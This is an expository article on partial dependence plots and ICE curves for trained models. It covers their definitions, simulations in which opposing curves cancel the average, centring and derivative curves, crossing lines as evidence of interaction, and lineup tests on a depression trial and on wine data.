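# Using ICE curves and partial dependence plots to find interactions and unrealistic regions in a trained classifier

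## How the two plots are made

Partial dependence plots (PDPs) and individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots help people see how a trained statistical model uses one of its inputs. Both need only the model's predictions, so they work on a neural network, a logistic regression or a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random variation of the data). An ICE plot has one curve for each case, such as a patient. The curve shows how the model's prediction for that patient changes as one input, such as age, varies while the patient's other inputs stay the same. A PDP has a single curve, the average of all the ICE curves.

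Friedman (2001) introduced the PDP in *Greedy function approximation* as a tool for interpreting boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) plotted the individual curves that the PDP averages and named them ICE curves; the preprint dates from 2013 and the journal version from 2015. Both plots are still in use, and the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) covers them together.

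### What a classifier outputs

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to classes, such as diabetic or not diabetic. Its inputs, such as age, blood pressure and glucose concentration, are called features. Most classifiers first compute a probability for each class, then use a separate rule to turn the probabilities into a class label. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for a widely used Python library, compares the first step to estimating the chance of rain and the second to deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library labels a two-class case positive when the probability of the positive class exceeds 0.5. This cut-off is often poor. Physicians looking for tumours may want to flag a patient at a much lower probability, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra test. In an insurance example on the same page,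 the best cut-off is around 0.02.

Labels make poor material for a plot. If a patient's predicted probability climbs from 0.10 to 0.45 as a feature changes, the label at the default cut-off stays the same, while a move from 0.49 to 0.51 flips it. So analysts usually plot the probability itself or its log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 has log-odds of about −2.2. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and differences near 0 or 1 that look tiny as probabilities become large on it. For more than two classes, Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, uses a related quantity, the logarithm of one class's probability minus the average logarithm over all the classes. With two classes this works out to exactly half the log-odds, so a reader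 comparing plots from different programs should check the vertical axis before comparing heights.

In a simple model, a reader can see how each feature affects the output from its coefficient, without a plot. Greenwell's example is an equation for home values in the Boston suburbs that Harrison and Rubinfeld published in 1978, which has one term for each of thirteen features. A random forest of 500 trees fitted to the same data has no such equation. It may predict well, but nobody can tell from its trees whether more rooms raise the predicted price, by how much, or for which neighbourhoods. ICE curves and PDPs recover that information by changing the input and recording what happens to the output.

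### From one case to an average

The procedure for an ICE plot is short.

1. Choose a feature and a list of values for it, the grid.
2. Take one case from the data and keep all its other features as they are.
3. Replace the chosen feature by each grid value in turn, and record the model's prediction each time.
4. Plot the predictions against the grid values, join them with a line, and go on to the next case.

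Nobody retrains the model at any point. Write $x$ for the chosen feature, $z_i$ for all the other features of case $i$, and $f$ for the trained model's output. The ICE curve of case $i$ is then

$$f^{(i)}(x) = f(x, z_i).$$

The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* illustrates the curves with a random forest that predicts cervical cancer. Each curve shows one woman's predicted probability of cancer as the age given to the model changes. For most women, the probability rises at around age 50. A few women have a high predicted probability even when the age is set low, and their curves hardly change with age.

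The PDP averages the curves at each grid value. Its definition refers to the whole population from which the cases come:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = E_{Z}\left[f(x, Z)\right] = \int f(x, z)\, p(z)\, dz,$$

where $p(z)$ is the distribution of the other features in the population. Since nobody knows $p(z)$ exactly, the plot uses the $N$ cases at hand:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, z_i).$$

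Greenwell describes the same calculation in a different order. The analyst copies the data table, replaces every value in the chosen feature's column with one grid value, runs the model on every row, and averages the predictions, then repeats this for the next grid value. The result is the same because each row's prediction is one point on that row's ICE curve.

The $p(z)$ in the formula does not depend on $x$, so when the calculation sets age to 80, it averages over the other features of everybody in the data, including the twenty-year-olds.

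The following example uses three invented patients. The feature is a blood marker with levels 1, 2 and 3, and the entries are predicted probabilities of a disease.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Patient B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Patient C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average (PDP) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Each patient's row is an ICE curve, and the bottom row is the PDP. As the marker level increases, the PDP rises from 0.33 to 0.40. The predicted risk rises about three times as much for patients A and B, but falls by 0.20 for patient C. Someone who saw only the PDP would miss these differences and conclude that a higher marker level goes with a somewhat higher predicted risk. With other numbers, the opposing curves could cancel out and make the PDP flat.

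Each patient has only one real marker level, so three of the nine predictions in the table are for real patients. The other six are for invented patients, who combine one person's other features with a marker level that person does not have. Some of these combinations may never occur in reality. Unlike a PDP alone, an ICE plot can mark each case's real value. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot there on each curve, so that a reader can see which part of the curve lies close to an actual observation.

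The PDP averages over the same patients at every level, so its changes between levels don't come from a change in who is averaged. This requires invented patients. Averaging only the patients who really have each level would avoid them, but would mix the feature's effect with other differences between patients. Suppose that A's real level is 1, B's is 2 and C's is 3. The averages are then 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40. They jump by 0.30 between levels 1 and 2, although no patient's own curve rises by more than 0.10 over that step. Most of the jump occurs because A and B are different people, with different values of all the other features.

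How much the invented cases matter depends on what the plot is for. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, distinguish a PDP that describes the trained model from one that stands in for the real relationship between the features and the outcome. If the aim is to describe the model, it is legitimate to study its behaviour at unusual inputs, and the calculation needs no special assumption. If the aim is to learn about the world, the predictions at invented cases must also be right. The data can guarantee this only if the features are independent of one another or if a further assumption, such as a known form for the relationship, makes up for the missing data.

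### Software, and a shortcut for trees

In R, the packages ICEbox, pdp and iml draw ICE curves, and in Python scikit-learn draws both plots. The default settings affect what a reader sees. Goldstein and colleagues evaluate each curve at every value of the feature that occurs in the data. By default, scikit-learn's *PartialDependenceDisplay* uses 100 equally spaced points between the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles, so at most one point on each curve matches the case's real value. It draws at most 1,000 ICE curves, chosen at random, but computes the average from the full data. Cutting off the outer percentiles removes the ends of the feature's range, where data are sparse, but it does not remove unrealistic combinations with other features.

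The full calculation needs one prediction for every case at every grid value, or 100,000 predictions for 1,000 cases and 100 grid values. Friedman proposed a faster method for decision trees, called "recursion" in scikit-learn's manual page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*. A tree reaches its prediction through a series of splits, each on one feature. At a split on the chosen feature, the method follows the branch that fits the grid value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. The PDP value is the weighted average of the predictions at the ends of these branches.

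This is fast, but it only approximates the average of the ICE curves. The shares at a split come from the training cases that reached it, and an earlier split on the chosen feature may have filtered those cases. Below a split on age, for example, the weights may reflect only the older patients, whereas the PDP formula averages over all patients. Liu and colleagues point out that when features are correlated, the error can remain even with unlimited data.

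The slower method is the right one for comparing the average with the individual curves, and in scikit-learn it is the only one that can produce ICE curves. The shortcut is the default for several kinds of tree model when the user asks for the average alone. For a classifier, the shortcut always plots the model's decision score rather than the probability. Adding ICE curves to such a plot can therefore change both the method and the scale of the vertical axis.

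### Interactions and the shape of the curves

Patient C's curve differs in shape from the other two because the model contains an interaction. Two features interact, in the definition that Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give, if the change in the prediction that results from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. For numerical features $x_j$ and $x_k$ the condition is

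$$E\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\, \partial x_k}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

The expression in the inner brackets measures how fast the slope along $x_j$ changes as $x_k$ moves. Squaring it prevents positive and negative values from cancelling in the average.

If the chosen feature interacts with none of the others, the model is additive in that feature, and its output splits into two parts:

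$$f(x, z) = g(x) + h(z).$$

In an additive model, the difference between the predictions for any two cases is $f(x, z_1) - f(x, z_2) = h(z_1) - h(z_2)$, which does not depend on $x$. The vertical distance between their curves is therefore the same everywhere, so all the ICE curves are parallel and the PDP has the same shape as each of them. Patients A and B fit this pattern because their curves stay 0.20 apart at every level, but patient C's curve is not parallel to theirs. The PDP alone cannot show whether the ICE curves are parallel, because a gently rising average can come from parallel curves or from curves that cross.

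Additivity also depends on the scale. The curves for A and B are parallel on the probability scale, but on the log-odds scale they are 1.35 apart at level 1 and 0.85 apart at level 3.

A formula from Liu and colleagues illustrates both plots: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ averages zero over the population. The mixed derivative is 2 everywhere, so the features interact. The PDP for $x_1$ is $x_1$, a straight line with slope 1. Each case's ICE curve is also a straight line, but its slope is $1 + 2x_2$, which is 3 when $x_2 = 1$ and −1 when $x_2 = -1$.

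With hundreds of real curves, differences in shape are hard to spot, because the curves start at different heights and lie on top of one another. Goldstein and colleagues offer two remedies. The centred ICE curve subtracts from each curve its own value at a reference point $x^*$:

$$f^{(i)}_{\text{cent}}(x) = f(x, z_i) - f(x^*, z_i).$$

All the curves then pass through zero at $x^*$ and show only the change from that point. With level 1 as the reference, patients A and B both have the centred values 0, 0.10 and 0.20, so their curves coincide, while patient C has 0, −0.05 and −0.20. In an additive model all centred curves would coincide. Goldstein and colleagues recommend the smallest or largest observed value as the reference. Engineers sometimes prefer the middle. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025), for example, anchors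 the curves at the centre or mean of the inputs. The choice of reference does not change the shape of any curve, but it moves the place where the curves appear to fan out, so a narrow bundle near the reference is not evidence that the feature has the same effect on every prediction there.

The derivative ICE curve deals with that weakness by plotting the slope at each value:

$$d^{(i)}(x) = \frac{\partial f(x, z_i)}{\partial x}.$$

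In an additive model the slope equals $g'(x)$ for every case, so the plot shows a single line. Where the lines spread out, the feature interacts with at least one other feature, and Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the slopes underneath to show these regions. For the three patients, the slopes are 0.10, 0.10 and −0.05 between levels 1 and 2, and 0.10, 0.10 and −0.15 between levels 2 and 3. The standard deviation grows from about 0.07 to 0.12, so the slopes differ more at the upper end.

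A random forest's prediction changes in small steps, so its raw slope is zero almost everywhere. Goldstein and colleagues therefore smooth each curve before differentiating it, which means the derivative plot depends partly on the smoothing. The textbook chapter on ICE also calls the plot slow to compute and "rather impractical".

Goldstein and colleagues tried all these plots on a random forest for the Boston housing data, with the average age of the homes in a district as the feature. The PDP was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. After centring, the curves of some districts rose with age and those of others fell, and the differences reached about 14% of the range of home values. The derivative curves were close to zero up to an age of about 60 and had both positive and negative values above it. Colouring the centred curves by number of rooms showed that the predicted value tended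 to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall in districts with smaller ones.

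## Simulated data in which the average curve is flat

Nobody knows how the age of homes really affects prices in the Boston data, so nobody can check whether the rising and falling curves there are right. In a simulation the researcher writes the rule that produces the data, and can compare the plots with it. Goldstein and colleagues used this rule:

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \varepsilon.$$

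The symbol $\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0)$ equals 1 when $X_3$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent, and each is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The noise $\varepsilon$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 observations and trained boosted trees on them, allowing each tree enough splits to combine all three features.

### Why the average cancels

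When $X_3$ is below 0, the last term of the rule vanishes and the slope in $X_2$ is −5. When $X_3$ is 0 or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = 5. Leaving out the noise, the ICE curve of case $i$ is therefore

$$f^{(i)}(x_2) = \begin{cases} 0.2x_{1i} - 5x_2 & \text{if } x_{3i} < 0,\\ 0.2x_{1i} + 5x_2 & \text{if } x_{3i} \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

Half of all cases fall on each side of 0, and $X_1$ averages 0, so the PDP is

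$$\mathrm{PD}(x_2) = 0.2\,E[X_1] - 5x_2 + 10x_2\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

The plots of the trained model matched this. The PDP for $X_2$ was almost flat, while the ICE plot had two bundles of nearly straight lines, one rising and one falling. A scatterplot of $Y$ against $X_2$ also makes the relationship obvious, because the points lie along two crossing lines. The scatterplot works here because nothing else in the data has much influence on $Y$. With a dozen strong features, the scatter could easily hide the pattern.

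The same result appears with a random forest instead of boosted trees. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a nearly identical simulation, with slopes of −6 and 6 and a forest of 500 trees. The PDP for $X_2$ was again almost flat, and the ICE curves sloped in opposite directions.

The PDP is exactly flat only when the cases split evenly on $X_3$. If a share $q$ of the cases has $X_3 \ge 0$, the slope of the PDP is $10q - 5$. With 520 such cases out of 1,000, the slope is 0.2, so $X_2$ would appear to matter exactly as much as $X_1$, although its effect on any single case is 25 times as large. With 700, the slope is 2, and the PDP would show a clear upward trend that is wrong for every case in the data. Friedman cautioned in 2001 that the PDP is a good summary of a feature's effect only when that effect does not depend too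 strongly on the other features.

The same cancellation can happen in a classifier. Suppose a classifier's log-odds followed the rule above, without the noise. At $X_2 = 1$, the predicted probability would be about 0.99 for half of the cases and about 0.01 for the other half. The PDP would be 0.5 there and at every other value of $X_2$. Someone who saw only this plot might drop $X_2$, even though it pushes most of the classifier's predictions close to 0 or 1.

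### Locating the interaction along the third feature

The picture changes when $X_3$ is the feature that varies. Under the rule, the prediction for a case is $0.2x_1 - 5x_2$ as long as $X_3$ is below 0, and $0.2x_1 + 5x_2$ from 0 upwards. Each ICE curve is level on both sides and has a step at 0, whose height is

$$(0.2x_1 + 5x_2) - (0.2x_1 - 5x_2) = 10x_2.$$

The ICE curve for a case with $X_2 = 0.8$ jumps by 8, the curve for a case with $X_2 = -0.8$ drops by 8, and the curve for a case with $X_2 = 0$ has no step. Since $X_2$ averages 0, the steps also average 0, so the PDP for $X_3$ is flat too.

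The derivative curves show where along $X_3$ the interaction occurs. Away from 0, every ICE curve is level, so all the slopes are 0. Near 0, some curves rise steeply and others fall steeply. In the boosted model, Goldstein and colleagues found that this spread in slopes was concentrated between about −0.025 and 0.025, where the standard deviation of the slopes peaks. They called such a stretch a region of interaction.

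The rule changes at a single point, so the width of the interval comes from the fitting and the plotting. Different trees can split at slightly different values, which spreads the step out, and the smoothing before the slope calculation spreads it further. Still, the interval covers only 2.5% of the feature's range, and about 25 of the 1,000 observations would fall inside it.

The region where an interaction appears depends on which feature is on the horizontal axis. With $X_2$ on the axis, the true slopes are −5 and 5 at every value, so their standard deviation is 5 across the whole plot and the interaction is not confined to a narrow region. With $X_3$ on the axis, the same interaction is concentrated at a single point.

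Peaks can also come from the model alone. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* describes a random forest simulation in which the derivative curves for $X_2$ differed most near $X_2 = 0$, and concludes that predictions there depend strongly on the other features. But the rule that generated the data has slopes of −6 or 6 everywhere, so it gives no reason for a peak, and at $X_2 = 0$ the value of $X_3$ doesn't affect the outcome. The peak comes from how this forest approximated two straight lines. With real data, where the rule is unknown, an analyst could easily mistake such a peak for a finding about the world.

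The curves also don't show which feature $X_3$ interacts with. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the steps along $X_3$ to interactions with both $X_1$ and $X_2$, although the rule connects $X_3$ only with $X_2$. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that ICE curves can reveal that a feature interacts with something, but other methods are needed to find which feature it interacts with.

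### A control without an interaction

Goldstein and colleagues also simulated data from an additive rule, $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, again with 1,000 observations, uniform features and a noise standard deviation of 1. Under this rule the ICE curve for $X_1$ is $x_1^2 + x_{2i}$. Every case has the same parabola, with slope $2x_1$, shifted vertically by its value of $X_2$.

This time the model was a generalized additive model, which adds up smooth curves. Goldstein and colleagues added a term for the product $X_1X_2$, which the rule does not contain. Without that term, the ICE curves would have been parallel by construction, so the plot could not have tested for an interaction. The term had little effect on the fitted model. The ICE curves were parabolas at different heights, and the derivative curves nearly coincided.

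The control would have been stronger if it had used the same kind of model as the first simulation. Boosted trees can pick up chance interactions from noise, so their curves might have been less tidy on the same additive data. To judge whether untidy curves are evidence of an interaction, Goldstein and colleagues suggest training the same kind of model on several data sets simulated without the interaction, then checking whether a viewer can pick out the real plot from among the simulated ones.

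The clinical guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) still teaches readers to tell additive effects from interactions by checking whether the ICE curves are parallel. A single feature can show both patterns. In the guide's plot for ST slope, a measurement from an electrocardiogram, the curves differ in shape between the first two categories and are mostly parallel between the second and third.

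A PDP cannot support this kind of reading. If the additive rule had an extra term $5X_1X_2$, the PDP for $X_1$ would still be the parabola $x_1^2$, because $X_2$ averages 0. In general, a term does not affect the PDP if it averages to zero over the other features at every value of the chosen one.

This is also why a flat PDP is not evidence that a model ignores a feature. A model that predicts $0.2X_1$ and does not use $X_2$ has a flat PDP for $X_2$, just as the first rule does. The ICE curves distinguish the two, because those of the model without $X_2$ are all horizontal. In the first simulation, the part of the rule that involves $X_2$ has a variance of about 8.3, against 0.013 for the part that involves $X_1$, so removing $X_2$ would leave a model with almost nothing to predict from.

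### A masked interaction of three features

More recent work shows that the problem persists with modern models and much more data. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, simulated the rule

$$Y = X_1^2\,X_2\,(1 + X_3) + \varepsilon,$$

with independent normal features. Their means are 0, −1 and −1, their standard deviations are 1, 1.5 and 0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. Because $1 + X_3$ averages 0, the PDP for $X_1$ is

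$$\mathrm{PD}(x_1) = x_1^2\,E[X_2]\,E[1 + X_3] = x_1^2 \cdot (-1) \cdot 0 = 0.$$

The ICE curve of case $i$ is the parabola $c_i x_1^2$, where $c_i = x_{2i}(1 + x_{3i})$. It opens upwards for some cases and downwards for others. The multipliers $c_i$ average 0 but have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so moving $X_1$ from 0 to 2 typically changes the outcome by several units, far more than the noise does.

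The PDP for $X_2$ is flat for the same reason. The PDP for $X_3$ is the falling line $-(1 + x_3)$. A reader of the three plots would conclude that only $X_3$ matters, although the outcome is a product of all three features. Plotting two features together does not always help. The joint PDP for $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a flat surface, because it still averages over $X_3$.

Liu and Hiabu trained three models on these data:

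- XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees;
- an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up effects of single features and pairs of features;
- tensor separation learning (TSL), their own method, which adds and subtracts products of one-feature curves.

They tuned each model over 20,000 trials and then trained it on 100,000 fresh observations, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. All three PDPs for $X_1$ were close to zero, but the ICE plots showed parabolas opening in both directions, widely spread around the flat average. The EBM showed this pattern even though it is limited to pairs of features and cannot reproduce a product of three exactly.

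### Summarising many curves

In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the ICE curves form two bundles. Here the multipliers vary continuously, so the curves fan out into what Liu and Hiabu call a "spaghetti plot". They object that an ICE plot reveals the hidden effect but gives the reader many curves and no single summary. To get one, an analyst has to choose and justify a further calculation, such as quantiles or a variance band. They also write that ICE curves do not indicate whether the underlying function is additive. That claim is too strong, since parallel curves indicate additivity in the chosen feature.

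TSL has a component that keeps opposite effects from cancelling by measuring the size of a feature's effect separately from its sign. In the simulation, this component recovered the parabola for $X_1$. But because it is part of the TSL model, it cannot help someone examine a random forest that is already in use.

Drawing fewer curves makes the plot easier to read, but the main risk is missing small groups. About 60% of the time, ten curves drawn at random would miss a group that makes up 5% of the cases. *SpICE* (2023), a paper on spatial data, notes that the software h2o draws only ten ICE curves, chosen at the deciles of the observed outcome, however large the data set is. The paper considers this too simple and suggests a stratified sample of semi-transparent curves.

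An importance score can replace the plot only if opposing ICE curves don't cancel out in it. One common score is the standard deviation of the PDP along the feature's range, which is zero when the PDP is flat. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) builds a score on PDPs but cautions that substantial interactions can make PDPs misleading. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* proposes taking the standard deviation of each ICE curve first and then averaging. The paper tests this on Goldstein and colleagues' rule, using the formula itself instead of a trained model.

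| Feature | Standard deviation of the PDP | Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | Spread of those standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.000 |
| $X_2$ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0.000 |
| $X_3$ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 |

$X_1$ has by far the weakest effect, but the PDP score ranks it first. The ICE score ranks it last. The right-hand column is meant to reveal interactions, since a feature that matters more for some cases than for others has a large spread. The column misses the interaction in $X_2$ because a line with slope −5 varies exactly as much as a line with slope 5. The paper acknowledges this and recommends looking at the curves as well.

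Comparing the two scores reveals the interaction in $X_2$, since 2.908 is far above 0.003. Equal scores, which the paper takes as a sign of no interaction, can also occur when there is one. For example, if a model predicts $X_1(2 + X_2)$, with $X_2$ between −1 and 1, the slopes in $X_1$ range from 1 to 3. They all have the same sign, so nothing cancels and the two scores are equal, but the spread is above zero. The centred ICE curves must coincide only when the scores are equal and the spread is zero, and coinciding curves rule out an interaction among the cases plotted.

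## A depression trial in which the curves cross

In a clinical trial, unlike in a simulation, nobody knows the rule that produced the data. Goldstein and colleagues drew ICE curves for a trial of two treatments for depression. The treatments worked about equally well on average, but the curves suggested that some patients would do better on one and some on the other.

The trial ran from 1996 to 2002 at the University of Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt University. It compared cognitive therapy, a form of one-to-one counselling, with the antidepressant paroxetine. Goldstein and colleagues left out the placebo group and kept the 156 patients on the two active treatments. The outcome was each patient's score on the Hamilton scale after about 15 weeks. On this scale, a clinician rates the symptoms of depression, and a lower score means milder symptoms.

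The model was Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Although BART is additive across trees, it can learn interactions between features because a single tree can split on treatment and then on marital status. Its inputs were the treatment and 37 other features, such as age, income and earlier medication. Its predictions accounted for about 40% of the variance in the training patients' scores, and would probably account for less in new patients.

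This model predicts a score, so it is not a classifier. The arguments below hold equally for predicted probabilities.

### The plot for treatment

Treatment has only two values, so each ICE curve is a straight line between two predictions, one for the treatment the patient received and one for the other treatment. The second case is invented, but it is less artificial than most invented cases because the trial assigned treatments at random, so any patient could have received either.

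The PDP was flat, but the individual lines crossed. After centring the lines on cognitive therapy, Goldstein and colleagues found that switching to paroxetine changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, a span of almost 20% of the observed range of scores. They then coloured the lines by marital status. The lines rose for most married patients, meaning the model predicted a better result for them on cognitive therapy, and fell for most unmarried patients, for whom it predicted a better result on paroxetine.

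Goldstein and colleagues call this range highly clinically significant. The usual threshold for clinical significance, from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, is a three-point difference between treatments, and only the patients at the two ends of the range reach it.

### Why crossing curves show an interaction

In an additive model, the gap between two cases' curves is the same everywhere. If the gap is zero, the curves coincide, and otherwise they never meet. Curves that cross do neither. More exactly, the curves of cases 1 and 2 cross between the feature values $a$ and $b$ if

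$$f(a, z_1) > f(a, z_2) \quad\text{and}\quad f(b, z_1) < f(b, z_2).$$

This definition also covers features with only two values, and tree models whose curves jump past each other without touching. The gap $f(x, z_1) - f(x, z_2)$ is positive at $a$ and negative at $b$, so it is not constant. A single pair of crossing curves is therefore enough to prove that the model is not additive in the chosen feature.

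The proof extends to other scales. Suppose an analyst replaces the output $f$ by $t(f)$, where $t$ is a strictly increasing function such as the log-odds of a probability. An increasing function keeps every pair of numbers in the same order, so

$$t(f(a, z_1)) > t(f(a, z_2)) \quad\text{and}\quad t(f(b, z_1)) < t(f(b, z_2)).$$

Two curves that cross on the probability scale also cross on the log-odds scale, so the rescaled model is not additive either.

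In *The Personalized Advantage Index*, DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014) analysed this trial's results with linear regression, after taking the square root of the Hamilton scores because the raw scores were not normally distributed. An interaction that appeared on only the raw scale or only the square-root scale would be a weak reason to give two patients different treatments.

Psychologists have discussed the problem since 1978, when Geoff Loftus explained that a change of scale can remove interactions that do not cross. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) shows how knowing this keeps researchers from drawing wrong conclusions about forgetting and ageing.

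Crossing alone does not show that two patients need different treatments. Here are four invented patients with predicted Hamilton scores.

| | Cognitive therapy | Paroxetine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 14 | 9 | −5 |
| Patient B | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Patient C | 15 | 17 | +2 |
| Patient D | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The lines for A and B cross, but both patients do better on paroxetine. The lines for C and D never cross, yet C does better on cognitive therapy and D on paroxetine. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether a patient's line rises or falls.

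Lines that run in opposite directions also show that no increasing rescaling of the predictions would make the model additive. In an additive model, moving from $a$ to $b$ changes every prediction by the same amount, $g(b) - g(a)$, so all the lines rise or all of them fall. An increasing function keeps each line's direction, so it cannot make the lines for C and D parallel. The depression plot had lines in both directions, so the interaction in the BART model does not depend on how the Hamilton scale spaces its points.

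*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the rule that some increasing transformation can remove any interaction whose lines do not cross. The rule requires that no lines cross or touch, both in the original plot and in a second plot of the same numbers with the patients on the horizontal axis and one line for each treatment. Patients C and D only appear to be a counterexample, because the lines cross in the second plot of their four numbers. When both plots meet the requirement, the rule holds if there are only two cases or only two feature values. With at least three of each, there may be no single rescaling that makes all the curves parallel.

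### Curves that fan out without crossing

A model can contain an interaction even if no curves cross. Take $f(x, z) = xz$, with both features positive. The ICE curve of each case is a straight line with slope $z$. For two cases with $z_1 > z_2$, the gap is

$$x z_1 - x z_2 = x(z_1 - z_2),$$

which is positive for every $x$ above 0. The curves never meet, but the gap is three times as large at $x = 3$ as at $x = 1$, so they are not parallel. An analyst who looked only for crossings would miss the interaction.

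This interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, because $\log(xz) = \log x + \log z$. Switching to the probability scale can also create an interaction, as *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes.

Some patterns without crossings are harder than others to attribute to rescaling. *The geometry of G × E*, a genetics paper, studies rescalings that are increasing and convex (curving upwards), such as the exponential function. These stretch high values more than low ones, so when they are applied to parallel ICE curves, all the gaps between the curves widen as the curves rise. If some gaps widen while others narrow over the same interval, an analyst can rule out this kind of rescaling as the cause.

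### What centring does to crossings

Centring forces all the curves to meet at the reference value. With a reference of 2, the centred curves of the model $xz$ are $(x - 2)z$, which cross at $x = 2$ although the original curves never cross. Centring can also hide a real crossing. With cognitive therapy as the reference, the lines for patients A and B both start at zero, and A's falls to −5 and B's to −1 without crossing.

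Readers should therefore look for crossings on the uncentred curves and for differences in shape on the centred ones. Centring does not change whether a curve rises or falls, so for a two-valued feature such as treatment, if some centred lines end above zero and others below, no rescaling can make the model additive.

### The lineup test

The proofs concern the trained model and do not show that marriage changes how real patients respond to treatment, because a flexible model can learn an interaction from chance patterns in 156 patients. Goldstein and colleagues check for this with the comparison mentioned for the additive simulation, in which a viewer tries to tell the real plot from simulated ones.

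Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed this kind of test and modelled it on a police lineup. Unlike an ordinary statistical test, the lineup doesn't require the analyst to say in advance which pattern counts as a discovery, because the viewer looks for anything unusual in all the plots, real and simulated.

Goldstein and colleagues adapted the lineup to ICE curves. For the depression trial, it works as follows.

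1. Fit a model in which treatment cannot interact with anything. Its prediction is the sum of one function of treatment and one function of the other 37 features, which may still interact among themselves. The fitting method, called backfitting, estimates each function in turn from what the other leaves unexplained.
2. Subtract these predictions from the real scores. Keep the size of each remainder, shuffle the plus and minus signs among the patients, and add the results back to the predictions. This gives a new set of scores in which treatment has the same expected effect on everyone.
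3. Train a BART model on the new scores in the same way as the original model, leaving it free to learn interactions, and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and place the real plot at random among them.
5. Ask a viewer to choose the plot that looks most different from the rest.

If treatment does not interact with the other features, the real plot looks like the other 19, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. A correct choice therefore rejects additivity at the 0.05 level. The result depends on how well the additive model in step 1 fits, because if it fits badly, the 19 plots do not show what additive data would look like.

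The test can be stricter with several viewers. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines the p-value as the probability that at least as many viewers as observed would choose the real plot if it did not differ from the others. If three viewers guessed independently, the probability that two or more would choose the real plot would be about 0.007.

In the depression lineup, Goldstein and colleagues found the real plot easy to identify and thought it would stand out even among more than 20 plots. They rejected the hypothesis that the effect of treatment is additive.

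### A weaker result for white wine

The second lineup used data on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. Each wine's quality score was the median of three tasters' blind ratings. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network on 11 chemical measurements and drew centred ICE curves for pH, which is higher in less acidic wines. The PDP rose in a straight line. The curves for high-alcohol wines mostly rose too, but many curves for low-alcohol wines fell at first and ended below their starting point. Between the lowest and highest pH, predicted scores varied by roughly 40% of the range of actual scores, about twice the figure for the depression trial.

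The lineup nevertheless gave weaker evidence. The real plot was among the most extreme of the 20, but one of the simulated plots had a similarly wide spread and similarly bent curves. A viewer who chose at random between these two would fail the test half the time. Goldstein and colleagues found only modest evidence of an interaction between pH and the other features.

The size of the spread in an ICE plot is therefore a poor guide to whether an interaction is real. A neural network trained on additive wine data can produce a wide spread, while a BART model trained on additive depression data apparently produces a much narrower one. Goldstein and colleagues also warn that neural network results depend heavily on settings such as the number of hidden units (the network's internal building blocks). A different network might have given a clearer or less clear lineup.

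### Who looks at the lineup

The 0.05 level holds only for a viewer who has not already seen the real plot. Goldstein and colleagues drew the real plots themselves, and they report only their own impressions of the two lineups. This matters little for the depression plot if that plot stands out as much as they say, but it matters more for the wine plot, where the choice was close.

The result of a lineup can also depend on the viewers' eyesight and the design of the plots, according to research cited in *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021). *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) cites experiments in which lineups detected the effect of a single feature about as well as a standard t-test. The researchers who ran those experiments still considered a lineup unnecessary where a conventional test exists.

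*Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) replaces the viewer with an image model that estimates how far each plot departs from what the null hypothesis predicts. The method rejects the null hypothesis if the real plot scores higher than all 19 others. It was built for plots of regression errors, so applying it to ICE plots would require separate training.

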